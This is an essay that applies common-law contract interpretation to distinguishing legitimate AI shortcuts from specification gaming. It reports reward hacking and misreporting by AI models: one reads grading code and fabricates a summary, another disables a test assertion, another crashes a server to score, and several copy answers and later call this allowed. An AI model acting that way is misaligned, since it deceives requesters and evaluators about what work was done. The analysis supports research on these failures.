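# Telling a Legitimate Shortcut from a Specification Violation: Contract Interpretation Applied to AI

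## Specification gaming and the contract comparison

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal wording of a task without producing the outcome its author wanted. Computer scientists have collected examples from AI systems for decades, mostly to prevent it. Recognizing it is a separate problem, because an AI system that takes an unforeseen shortcut may have cheated the person who set the task or done that person a favor, and the two can look alike from outside. Common-law courts have long faced a version of this problem when one party to a contract has done what the text literally requires, the other party is unhappy, and a judge has to decide whether the first party kept the bargain.

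A case from late 2025 shows how opinions divide. Anthropic was testing its language model Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service jobs in which a model has to follow a company's written policy. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later than booked. The airline's policy prohibited flight changes on basic economy bookings, but it allowed every passenger to change cabin and passengers in other cabins to change flights. Claude planned to upgrade the customer first and then change the flights.

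The benchmark's designers had expected a refusal, so the attempt scored as a failure. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic calls the same attempt an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, but cautions that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking (another name for specification gaming). In the system card, the technical report on the same model, Anthropic instead treats the upgrade as a loophole leading to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent", and adds that the model could move the customer back to a cheaper cabin once the flights had changed. Anthropic thus judged the same behavior differently in the two documents, without getting any facts wrong in either. The choice between these judgments also affects the score. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, which addressed the loopholes along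 with other grading faults, the model scored 87.8 percent, compared with roughly 70 percent on the original (the system card lists both 67.9 and 70.1).

### What the usual definition covers

The requester is the person or organization whose request the AI system is carrying out, and the request is everything the requester asked for, including policies and stated limits. A specification is the written form of the request, such as a prompt, a policy, a set of tests or a reward function, which is a formula that scores what a system does during training. The grader is the program, person or other model that checks the result and scores it.

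A grader usually checks much less than the requester cares about. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a small office task built around that gap. A model had to work through a folder of assignments and save its answers to a file, but one assignment file, which should have contained an article to summarize, was empty. The grading code checked only that every assignment had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, opened the grading code, and then made up a summary of a nonexistent article. It got a high score for an answer that nobody who wanted a summary would have accepted.

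The definition at the head of this section comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind survey of about 60 such cases. Its lead example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which was easier than picking it up and placing it on the blue one.

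In their account, whether that is a failure depends on what the exercise was for. Someone developing a learning algorithm wants to know how well it pursues whatever objective it has, so the flipped block is a good result because the algorithm found an unexpected way to do exactly what the designers had rewarded. Similarly, researchers who use Atari games to compare algorithms need not care whether a high score came through a loophole. But the flip is useless to someone who wants stacked blocks. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the algorithm. They warn that the same small error in a specification can do more damage as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate wrong solution that a weak one would have missed.

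They also compare the flipped block with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move startled experts and turned out to be pivotal. Both solutions were novel and scored well. They write that the two kinds of solution lie on a spectrum and that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

Sometimes the same people hold both opinions at once. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such episodes, describes a controller trained to hold plasma steady in a fusion reactor in Switzerland. To the physicists' astonishment, it succeeded, partly by using magnetic coils installed for another purpose. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy, but asked the researchers never to use it again because the mechanical strain might break the machine. Nobody had told the controller not to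 use the coils this way, because anyone who worked there would have thought it too obvious to say.

### Where the definition stops

"Literal specification met, intent missed" adequately describes specification gaming, but it doesn't include a method for determining the intent, which is the difficulty in a disputed case.

The word "unintended" is part of the trouble because it can mean unforeseen or unwanted. Dharna and colleagues also describe Mario Krenn, a physicist who wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments and assumed that the equipment he allowed it could produce entangled states of at most nine dimensions. The program found a design with ten. Krenn had not foreseen this, but he was delighted. Gaming therefore has to mean something unwanted. But a requester who never imagined a route had no wish about it when making the request. Since there is often no past intention to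 consult, we have to judge what the request, fairly understood, required in circumstances its author did not consider.

Asking the requester afterwards what they wanted is of limited help, because a person who dislikes the result has an incentive to remember the request as narrower than it was.

Experimenters can mostly avoid this problem because they design the test settings themselves. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly, and they decided in advance which actions in their eight settings were unintended. Even those decisions can be disputed. In one setting, a model has to write code that passes a list of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer, and the researchers count passing them all as gaming. A programmer told to make the tests pass might disagree. The researchers' reading is still better, since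 by default they gave the model a command for backing out if it noticed a mistake, but this is an argument about what the instructions mean. Their definition also gives an odd result for the airline ticket. Claude's upgrade scored badly, so it was not gaming, whatever the airline would have thought of it. The 2020 definition does not require a high score, so under it the answer depends entirely on what the airline meant.

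### Contracts and what they leave out

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, and its contents are called terms. An express term is one the parties stated in words, and an implied term binds them although nobody stated it. A party who fails, without a legal excuse, to do what a term requires commits a breach. The other party can then claim compensation or, in serious cases, refuse to continue.

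*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seller who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday to a buyer who agrees to pay $200. The agreement looks complete because its express terms cover quantity, day and price. But the parties presumably did not mean that the seller would owe peas after a hurricane wiped out the crop, or that the buyer would owe $200 for rotten ones. A seller who delivered 100 pounds of rotten peas on Tuesday would satisfy every express term, just as flipping the Lego block satisfied the written specification. A court would have little trouble ruling against that seller.

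Economists call the ideal alternative a complete contingent contract, which fixes what each side owes for every possible action in every possible state of the world, leaving nothing to dispute. Economists and lawyers have recognized for decades that such a contract is routinely impossible to write. In a table, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair the reasons for this with reasons why designers of AI systems get reward functions wrong.

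People who draft contracts cannot think of every contingency, and neither can people who design rewards. In AI, this leads to harmful side effects on things the reward leaves out. Drafting and engineering also take time and money, so at some point drafters and designers deliberately stop adding detail. Contracts also leave out matters that are important to the parties but that nobody can describe precisely or prove to a court at reasonable cost. Similarly, there are rewards that nobody yet knows how to implement. For example, a designer can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers.

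Other gaps are deliberate. Parties who expect to learn more plan to renegotiate, much as designers plan to revise a reward after seeing what it produces. Parties may also leave a point open for a third party to settle if a dispute arises. The table lists the same reason for AI, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI systems would need special institutions to settle such disputes. Finally, a party may have a strategic reason to keep quiet about a contingency, because mentioning it would give away private information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that this parallel is loose, since machines and designers do not bargain over rewards. Their AI examples are designers who withhold information from a learning system so that it copes better with new settings, and a possible future system that hides information so that nobody rewrites its reward.

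Economists have found that trying to close a contract's gaps with more measurement can backfire. A repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to tell customers that sound cars need work, because a manager can count repairs but can't easily check a diagnosis. Sometimes the better contract leaves out something easy to measure, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the same is true of rewards for AI systems.

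They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If that is right, a gap in a specification does not show that the requester was careless or that the performer was entitled to exploit it. Courts have long had to decide what incomplete contracts require, by interpreting ambiguous words and supplying terms that the parties left out. Because people know this, they can make incomplete agreements with some confidence, and a mover whose contract covers only boxes still walks around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of keeping AI systems to their designers' purposes will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

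### Who stands for whom

In economics, the principal is the person who wants something done, and the agent is the one who does it. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to language models. The developer or user is the principal, the model is the agent, and the contract is a pair consisting of an action and its reward, so a user who types a prompt implicitly proposes a contract. A slightly different mapping works better for judging shortcuts, in which the requester is the party who ordered the work, the AI system is the party who performs it, and the specification is the written contract. The grader is more like an inspector who signs off on a delivery than a judge. An inspector may mistakenly accept defective goods or reject good ones, but neither mistake changes what the seller owed.

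The comparison with contracts is imperfect. Human agents have interests of their own, whereas an AI system has, in principle, only the goal its designer gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that the system pursues the goal the designer wrote down, and when that differs from the goal the designer had in mind, the interests of the two sides diverge again. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) also note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems are not currently legal persons. Because nobody can sue Claude for breach, the comparison covers the law's way of reasoning but not its remedies.

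Researchers have also applied other branches of law to AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses methods for interpreting statutes to make models apply ambiguous written principles more consistently. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) turn to agency law, which gives an agent implied authority to do some things the principal never mentioned. Both approaches suit parts of the problem, but contract law has the advantage of also covering performance that is nearly but not quite what the other side ordered, and many AI shortcuts fit that description.

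All of this assumes that readers can infer unstated intent from what the parties stated. Many legal scholars have doubted this, arguing that when a contract doesn't address an issue, a judge has little to rely on except commercial defaults and personal preference. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested this in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real signed contracts, removed a term the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document and a scenario in which the missing term would matter. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and language models 88 percent. The models' accuracy fell to about 60 percent when the parties had chosen something unusual, which is a real limitation because requests that lead to disputes may well be the unusual ones. Still, a document evidently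 contains a good deal of information about terms missing from it.

Recovering intent from a long commercial document is a different skill from picking up a group's unwritten rules by watching it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, 2026) placed a newcomer model among other models that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". Newcomers given only a memory of earlier rounds largely failed to learn the rule. Those given extra machinery for inferring rules did better, but they also copied harmless quirks that nobody enforced. The rules were deliberately arbitrary, so the result is weak evidence about terms with an obvious commercial purpose. But it is a reason not to assume that a model which predicts a missing clause well will also notice every unspoken limit on a job, and a model may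 still break the limits it does notice.

### Six questions

A legitimate shortcut is an unforeseen, easier way to fulfill the request, while a specification violation breaks an express or implied term, even if the grader scores it as a success. Telling them apart requires answering six questions in order, because one must know what the result should have been before measuring how far it falls short.

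1. What did the requester ask for? Instructions, policies and tests may come from different people and may conflict.
2. What do the words mean? A reader can keep to their ordinary sense, or prefer the sense that serves their evident aim.
3. What went without saying? The fusion physicists' unspoken wish to keep their reactor in one piece belongs here.
4. Did the system interfere with the grader? A score is poor evidence of performance if the system altered the thing that produced it.
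5. How large is the shortfall? The requester may have received nearly everything the request was for, or nothing of use.
6. What did the system know, and what did it disclose? A ticket agent who tells the airline about the upgrade route is in a different position from one who records it as an ordinary upgrade.

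## Step one: settle what was asked

When two parties disagree about what they agreed to, common-law courts apply the objective standard, under which words mean what a reasonable reader with the parties' shared background would take them to mean. A party's private intention counts only as far as their words or conduct revealed it.

A Missouri employment dispute shows how the rule works. Embry ran the sample department of a wholesale dry goods company for $2,000 a year under a written contract that ended on December 15, 1903. Eight days later he told the company's president, McKittrick, that he would quit immediately unless he got a contract for another year. According to Embry, McKittrick asked how the department was doing, told him "Go ahead, you're all right", and added that he should get his men out and not worry. Embry went back to work. In February the company told him that it had to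 cut costs and would dismiss him on March 1. McKittrick testified that he had been busy preparing for a stockholders' meeting when they spoke and had told Embry to see him later.

The trial judge told the jury that Embry could win only if both men had intended to make a contract. On appeal, Judge Goode ruled in *Embry v. Hargadine* (1907) that this was wrong. If a reasonable man would have taken McKittrick's answer as a yes, and Embry did take it as a yes, they had a contract, whatever McKittrick privately meant. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whose account of the conversation was true.

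"Go ahead, you're all right" means very little on its own. It amounted to a renewal because of what both men knew when McKittrick said it: Embry had just threatened to leave, McKittrick had put him off before, and Embry had only a few days left to look for other work before the new year. Any unspoken plan McKittrick may have had to deal with the matter after his meeting was not part of what both men knew.

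The test also has a subjective half, which requires that Embry himself understood the answer as a yes. So a performer who can see that the other person means something narrower can't rely on how a stranger would have read the words. This matters for AI systems that write down the requester's likely meaning in their reasoning and then act on a more convenient interpretation.

### The fighter jet

The claimant in *Leonard v. Pepsico* found a cheap route that the company almost certainly did not foresee. *Contracts Class Simulation* (Mark, 2024) reprints Judge Kimba Wood's 1999 opinion, which begins by describing a television commercial for a promotion in which customers collected points from Pepsi packages and exchanged them for merchandise. In the commercial, a teenager gets ready for school while captions price his T-shirt at 75 points, his sunglasses at 175 and his leather jacket at 1,450.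 He then lands a Harrier fighter jet beside the school's bicycle rack, and a last caption prices the jet at 7,000,000 points.

John Leonard first planned to collect the points by consuming Pepsi products, but soon realized that he could never buy enough. He then found that the rules let customers who were short of points buy more for ten cents each, if they sent at least fifteen original points with the order. At that rate the jet would cost about $700,000, while a Harrier actually cost roughly $23 million. Leonard raised the money through acquaintances. In March 1996 he sent in fifteen points, a check for $700,008.50, and an order form on which he had written "1 Harrier Jet". The company handling the orders returned the check with an apology and some coupons for free products.

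Leonard lost in Wood's court and again on appeal, in the Second Circuit's *John D.R. Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (2000). Wood ruled against him on three grounds. One, that there was no signed writing, which New York law required for a sale of goods at $500 or more, is not relevant here. The other two concern how to read what PepsiCo had published.

Wood held that an advertisement is ordinarily an invitation to place an order, which the seller can then accept or refuse. This one also left the details to a catalog. The catalog's order form listed 53 items, from a jacket patch at 15 points to a mountain bike at 3,300, but the jet was not among them. Leonard admitted noticing that the jet was missing but said this had not affected his understanding of the offer, and Wood replied that it should have.

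She also held that no reasonable viewer would have thought the company was serious. The teenager flew without a helmet, no school would give a student's fighter jet somewhere to land, and a Harrier is built to destroy targets on the ground. Earning the points by drinking Pepsi would take about 190 Pepsis a day for a hundred years. Even a viewer who didn't know what a Harrier costs would realize that $700,000 was too good to be true, and Leonard knew the real price because it was in his business plan.

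Leonard had asked for evidence of what PepsiCo's employees thought of the commercial and how other viewers responded. Wood refused both requests because the employees' thoughts were private intention, and other people's belief in the jet would not make that belief more reasonable. Leonard also pointed out that PepsiCo had later raised the caption to 700,000,000 points and then added "Just Kidding", which he argued would have been unnecessary if nobody could have taken the first version seriously. Wood answered that the company may have wanted to protect itself from lawsuits by unreasonable people. The same caution applies when someone corrects an AI task. The airline tasks that scored Claude's cabin upgrade as a failure now exist in a corrected version, but the correction doesn't establish whether the original policy allowed the upgrade.

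Leonard lost because he was wrong about what the points could buy. The catalog openly sold points for ten cents each, and Wood found no fault with buying them. She contrasted his case with *Payne v. Lautz Bros.* (1916), in which a coupon broker bought a soap company's coupons in bulk and claimed 4,000 return trips to a nearby beach in exchange. The soap company can hardly have wanted that, but the broker won. The company's advertisement contained no restrictions and did not refer customers to any other document.

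Both *Embry* and *Leonard* are about whether a contract existed at all, whereas an AI system usually has a real request to interpret. Their method of reading still applies, because courts read the terms of an existing contract in the same way.

### Putting the request together

Leonard treated one part of what PepsiCo had published as if it were the whole. An AI system can make the same mistake, because the request it receives usually has several parts. The user types an instruction. The operator, the business that has deployed the model in its own product, may have set policies, such as the airline's rules on ticket changes. The model's developer may have published standing principles about how it should behave in any product. Earlier messages, the files in the folder, and what any competent reader knows about the world provide background.

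These pieces have to be read together. A customer who asks the airline's agent to move a flight is asking within the airline's policy, much as the commercial offered merchandise within the limits of the catalog. The customer can't waive the policy, because it belongs to the airline. Reading all of the documents together resolves a surprising number of disputes. If a policy and an instruction still can't both be followed, or if a policy can be read two ways, someone has to choose, and step two covers that choice.

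Only material that the performer could have known about counts. In another case from the opinion that Mark reprints, a Minneapolis store advertised three fur coats, worth up to $100, for $1 each, first come, first served. Morris Lefkowitz arrived with his dollar, but the store refused to sell to him because its "house rules" limited the offer to women. The court held that Lefkowitz had met every term of the advertisement and had a contract. An operator's policy that nobody gave to the model is like that house rule. A developer's principles count only if they are published, because operators and users could then have read them before choosing the model, and everyone involved can fairly take them as given. An unpublished principle may influence what the model does, but it isn't part of what the requester asked for.

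The background is the hardest piece to assemble, because an AI system's knowledge is lopsided. A language model knows roughly what a fighter jet costs, and a reader with that knowledge should notice when a bargain is absurd. The same model may know nothing about the office it is working in, including things that every employee there regards as obvious. It is fair to hold the system to general knowledge, to whatever the requester gave it, and to what it could easily have looked up. It isn't fair to hold it to last Tuesday's meeting. (Whether the reasonable reader should be a person at all, or a comparable AI system, is a question about how well the contract doctrines fit AI systems.)

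Anyone judging a shortcut should use the prompt and policies that were in force when the system acted, not later, improved versions. Wood likewise considered only the commercial that Leonard had seen.

### Why the tests are not the request

That list leaves out tests because they are used to grade the work. They are evidence, often very good evidence, of what the requester wanted, but a system can pass them without doing what the requester asked.

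The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found examples in its own evaluation logs. In one of its benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, models must fix real bugs from open-source software. An evaluator presumably wants the model to repair the bug described in the report, but the grading program checks only whether the code passes a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of particular behaviors. In one task, an assertion (a line that halts the program if a required condition is false) failed because some keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's model o4-mini instead commented out the assertion so that it would not run, and submitted that as its solution.

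The model had the bug report, and any programmer who read it would understand that the job was to deal with the overlap, so we can judge this without asking the evaluators what they privately wanted. CAISI found that o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by disabling checks or writing special code for the test cases.

Tests are mostly useful for filling in details. If a bug report asks for an error message without specifying its wording, and a visible test checks for a particular sentence, a sensible programmer will use that sentence. The test is a sample of what the requester expects, but the requester may expect other things too, just as a buyer who checks ten apples from a crate hasn't agreed to accept rot in the rest. A hidden test can't supply details, because the system never saw it.

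Sometimes a user asks only for passing tests. The tests are then part of the instruction, and the remaining difficulty is deciding what "make the tests pass" means.

### Valid measurement and fair reading

Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the center's findings, say a model cheats on an evaluation when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented, so that the measurement is no longer valid. Their definition doesn't use the objective standard. They divide the cases into solution contamination, where the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a fault in the automatic scoring.

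Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, though these figures are lower bounds. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a secret string, 0.3 percent of logs contained a success from looking up the string or a walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1 percent for looking up a later version of the code and 0.2 percent for disabling assertions. The rate was 4.8 percent on an internal version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to attack a server through a known vulnerability. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would send the server into an infinite loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

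In the background to these findings, which NIST (the standards agency that houses the center) published in late 2025, the evaluators explicitly treat only the evaluator's intent as relevant to a measurement's validity. They do not ask whether the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was unwelcome. They call a model's willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions "a separate and important issue".

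This standard is compatible with *Embry*, where private intention counted for nothing, because the two answer different questions. A benchmark score is supposed to be evidence of a skill. If a model copied the answer from a walkthrough, its score is not evidence of hacking skill, even if nobody had prohibited walkthroughs. The evaluator should throw the score out, but whether the model is to blame depends on what it had been told.

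In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the evaluators acknowledge that they never told models not to look up walkthroughs or secret strings on Cybench. They also hadn't told models to use the specified vulnerability on CVE-Bench. Successes obtained in these ways were invalid as measurements, but whether they also violated the request is arguable. I think the better reading is that they did, because someone who enters a puzzle contest presumably knows that copying the answer isn't solving the puzzle. However, the evaluators also regarded some internet use on these tasks as legitimate, such as consulting documentation, and hadn't specified which uses were allowed.

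A rule can also prohibit something the evaluators would accept. An older CVE-Bench prompt limited models to the information, files and machines provided to them, yet the evaluators thought it reasonable to download the target's source code, since human researchers often do. Downloading it therefore broke an express rule without harming the measurement, and models that obeyed the rule may have received scores that understated their ability. CAISI has since rewritten the rule to allow downloading and inspecting the source code, but it still prohibits searching for exploit code or detailed analyses of the vulnerability.

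The evaluator's intent is therefore the right standard for deciding whether to keep a score or whether two models' scores are comparable. Dissatisfied customers, and developers deciding how far to trust a model, want to know whether the system complied with its request, and for that the objective standard is the right one. Swapping the standards would lead evaluators to keep worthless scores because a prompt was badly drafted, and would hold systems responsible for rules nobody had given them.

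The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a definition closer to contract law. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly prohibit. When AISI asked models about their own attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time and often described them as allowed. AISI accepts that some of this may be genuine misunderstanding. Under the objective standard, a genuine misunderstanding is not enough to excuse the model, just as Leonard's belief that he had been offered a jet, even if sincere, was not enough to create a contract. The test is whether a reasonable reader of the same scope and rules would have made the same mistake.

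### What Erdős asked

The mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved problems scattered across decades of papers. In early 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began listing them for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and he put the list on a website. In December 2025 a team led from Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, the 700 problems still marked as open.

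*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's built-in verifier passed 212 of the answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians set 12 aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the problem Erdős intended. (Five of these answers seemed to be new, and the other eight were to problems already solved in the literature.) The remaining 50 were valid answers to some other reading of the problem, often a trivial one.

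These numbers are a poor measure of what AI can do now. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls later solutions to much more important problems on the list, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed. But the 50 misdirected proofs are still an unusually clear example of correct work that wasn't what the requester wanted.

Most of these failures came from differences in conventions. In number theory, for example, a "convolution" can combine two functions by running over pairs of numbers that add up to n, or over pairs that multiply to n. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia, which often used a different, equally valid meaning. Other failures came from errors or omissions in the text on the website or in Erdős's own papers.

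Erdős Problem #728 shows how small omissions in a problem's wording can let in an easy answer. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. Roughly, the question is whether a + b can exceed n by more than a constant multiple of log n when a and b are both larger than a small fraction of n. As written, this is easy to answer. If a and b both equal n, both products become n! × n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is far more than log n. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems written in the computer language Lean, attributes the fault to the source, which omitted an upper limit on the excess and the condition that the fraction be small. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) presents an AI-generated proof of a version that rules out the easy answer by keeping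 a and b below n by a fixed proportion and confining the excess between two multiples of log n.

A computer proof checker would not have caught the omission. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians cared about. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes the same point about weakened formal versions of a conjecture. Satisfying even a nearly perfect grader like Lean is therefore different from fulfilling the request.

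Insofar as the 50 misses came from missing conventions, the team was mainly responsible. Bloom wrote his entries for himself and for readers of his site, and the team left out his conventions when it turned those entries into prompts. As far as Aletheia was concerned, the conventions were house rules. This judgment would change if the system knew where a problem came from and could easily have opened the site, because it would then be in the same position as Leonard, who had the catalog.

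The drafting side is also responsible when the source contains a flaw that a competent reader would miss. For problem 75, about infinite graphs, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question as written. Bloom had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but the paper had misstated the problem, which Erdős stated correctly elsewhere. Feng and colleagues learned of this only after consulting outside experts. It would be harsh to expect Aletheia to notice an error that its graders had missed.

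An obvious flaw is different, because a reader who finds that a supposedly open problem has a trivial solution when a and b equal n ought to suspect a missing condition, just as Leonard ought to have suspected a $700,000 jet. The suspicion should be weaker in mathematics, since Feng and colleagues found that some of the open problems were easy and had merely been obscure. The performer can therefore solve the problem as written and point out that the statement looks defective. This is a realistic expectation, since Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), list the correction of a misprint in problem 1041 among the results of their work on the Erdős problems. A system that notices the defect but presents the trivial answer as a breakthrough shares the responsibility with whoever drafted the problem.

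## Step two: read the words by letter or by purpose

A literal reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, while a purposive reading prefers the meaning that serves the text's evident aim. The two usually give the same result, but when they differ, whether a shortcut counts as a violation can depend on which reading the judge uses.

English courts have argued about this choice in a line of cases that began in 1997. The judges all accept the objective standard described in step one, but they disagree about how far a document's purpose can change what its words seem to mean.

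### The badly drafted claim form

In the late 1980s, many British homeowners, mostly elderly and retired, mortgaged their houses on bad financial advice and invested the money, mainly in bonds linked to share prices. Share prices and house prices then fell, interest rates rose, and the homeowners lost heavily. A compensation fund paid back part of their losses. In return, they signed a form transferring to the fund their claims against everyone else responsible.

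Under the form's one exception, investors kept "Any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" against the building society that had lent them the money, if the claim would reduce what they owed it. (Rescission here means undoing the mortgage.) By ordinary grammar, "or otherwise" extends the exception to claims of every kind, so the investors would have kept their right to sue the building society for damages. The fund wanted to bring those claims itself, and argued that the exception covered only claims to undo the mortgage. To get that meaning, a reader has to move the opening bracket and the word "whether", so that the clause reads "Any claim sounding in rescission (whether for undue influence or otherwise)".

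The fund won in *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (1997), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Lord Hoffmann thought the bracketed words were so strange that the drafting must have gone wrong. He compared them to a lease that bans "any pets (whether neutered Persian cats or otherwise)". An explanatory note sent with the form told investors, without qualification, that they were giving up their rights against anyone else. Lord Hoffmann also thought it very odd that the fund would take over the damages claim against the investors' solicitors but leave the investors with a claim against the building society for the same loss.

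Hoffmann used the case to restate the law. He wrote that dictionaries and grammars give the meaning of words, but a document means what a reasonable person who knew the background would understand the parties to have meant by its words. The background can even show that the parties used the wrong words or syntax. He added that people do not easily accept that others have made linguistic mistakes, especially in formal documents, so a reader needs a good reason to find one.

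Lord Lloyd dissented. He found the drafting slovenly but the meaning clear, and thought the ordinary meaning made good sense. The fund had compensated most investors for only between half and three quarters of their losses, so they had reason to keep a claim against the lender. More than 500 of them had sued building societies. He accepted purposive interpretation where a court can identify the purpose with reasonable certainty, but warned that "creative interpretation is another thing altogether".

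### Ships, chalets and classic cars

The UK Supreme Court's *Rainy Sky SA v Kookmin Bank* (2011) dealt with wording that had two plausible meanings. Six buyers had each ordered a ship for $33.3 million, payable in five instalments, and a bank had guaranteed refunds of instalments paid before delivery. The second paragraph of the guarantee listed events that entitled a buyer to a refund, such as the total loss of the ship. In the third paragraph, the bank promised to pay "all such sums due to you under the contract". When the shipbuilder got into financial trouble, the buyers asked for their money back. The bank replied that "such sums" meant the refunds listed in the second paragraph, which did not mention insolvency. The buyers said the phrase meant the instalments, which the third paragraph had mentioned a few lines earlier.

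The bank won in the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Patten reasoned that a court must follow the most natural meaning unless the result is so extreme that the parties can't have intended it. The judges had not been present at the negotiations, so they could not rule out that the shipbuilder had been unable to get cover for its own insolvency and the buyers had decided to take the risk.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Lord Clarke held that if the words allow two meanings, a court can choose the one that makes better business sense without first finding the other absurd. The buyers would most need a guarantee in an insolvency, and the bank had offered no credible reason why anyone would have excluded it. Lord Clarke admitted that the buyers' reading gave the second paragraph little to do. But he also held that a court must apply unambiguous language even if the result is commercially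 improbable.

The UK Supreme Court relied on that limit to decide *Arnold v Britton and Others* (2015), a dispute at a holiday park in South Wales. The tenants of 25 chalets had 99-year leases that required each of them to pay "a proportionate part" of the landlord's expenses for looking after the park, "the yearly sum of Ninety Pounds" in the first year, increasing by "Ten Pounds per hundred" every year after that. Most of the park's other chalets had almost the same clause, except that the charge rose every three years.

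A charge of £90 that rises by 10 percent a year is 90 × 1.1ⁿ pounds after n years. If it rises every three years, n counts only completed three-year periods. For a lease granted in 1980, the two versions give these annual charges:

| Year | Rising every year | Rising every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | £90 | £90 |
| 1990 | £233 | £120 |
| 2000 | £605 | £159 |
| 2015 | £2,529 | £257 |
| 2072 | about £578,600 | £1,570 |

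The tenants argued that nobody could have meant this. They wanted the court to read "up to" into the clause before the £90, so that they would owe a fair share of the real costs, capped at the rising figure.

The tenants lost by four to one. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the majority read the first half of the clause as describing what the payment was for and the second half as fixing its amount. Annual inflation had been above 10 percent in the 1970s and for much of the 1980s, so a fixed 10 percent rise was a gamble that either side might have won. Courts must judge commercial common sense as of the date of the contract, and they do not rescue people from imprudent deals. Four of the tenants' leases originally had the three-year version and were changed to the yearly one between 1998 and 2002, when inflation was about 3 percent. The majority called this extraordinary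 but enforced those leases too.

Lord Carnwath, dissenting, pointed out that a payment can be a share of a varying cost or a fixed sum, but not both. He therefore thought the clause was ambiguous, and the landlord's reading so improbable that only the clearest words would justify it. Smith (2015), in *Case Comment*, reports that the majority answered that a court should not invent a lack of clarity as an excuse for departing from the natural meaning.

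In 2017 the same court considered whether *Arnold* had been a retreat from *Rainy Sky*. Capita had bought a company that mainly sold insurance for classic cars, then learned that the company's telephone staff had misled customers. The company reported itself to the regulator, and customers were compensated. The sellers had promised to cover losses from mis-selling "following and arising out of claims or complaints" registered with the authorities, but no customer had complained. The sellers' side won in the Court of Appeal, where its lawyer argued that *Arnold* had "rowed back" from *Rainy Sky*. Capita appealed, saying that this argument had led the Court of Appeal to put too much weight on the words and too little on the background.

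All five UK Supreme Court judges ruled for the sellers, even though it seems odd to protect a buyer less when the company reports its own misconduct than when a customer discovers it. According to the court's press summary, the contract also contained broad warranties about regulatory compliance, on which Capita had two years to claim and apparently did not. Alongside those warranties, a narrower promise with no time limit looks like a sensible part of the deal.

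Lord Hodge, giving the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Wood v. Capita Insurance Services Limited* (2017), described textual and contextual reading as tools for the same job and said their usefulness depends on the document. Skilled professionals may have drafted a long contract so carefully that the text answers most questions. Background matters more for a short, informal agreement, and for the unclear passages that compromise and deadlines leave in professional contracts. He insisted that the earlier decisions in *Rainy Sky* and *Arnold* had taken the same approach.

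This states the rule fairly. However, the judges in both cases accepted the rule and still disagreed about whether the words had a second meaning. Patten saw one natural meaning where Clarke saw two. In *Arnold*, Carnwath also saw two, but the majority saw only one.

### What American judges may look at

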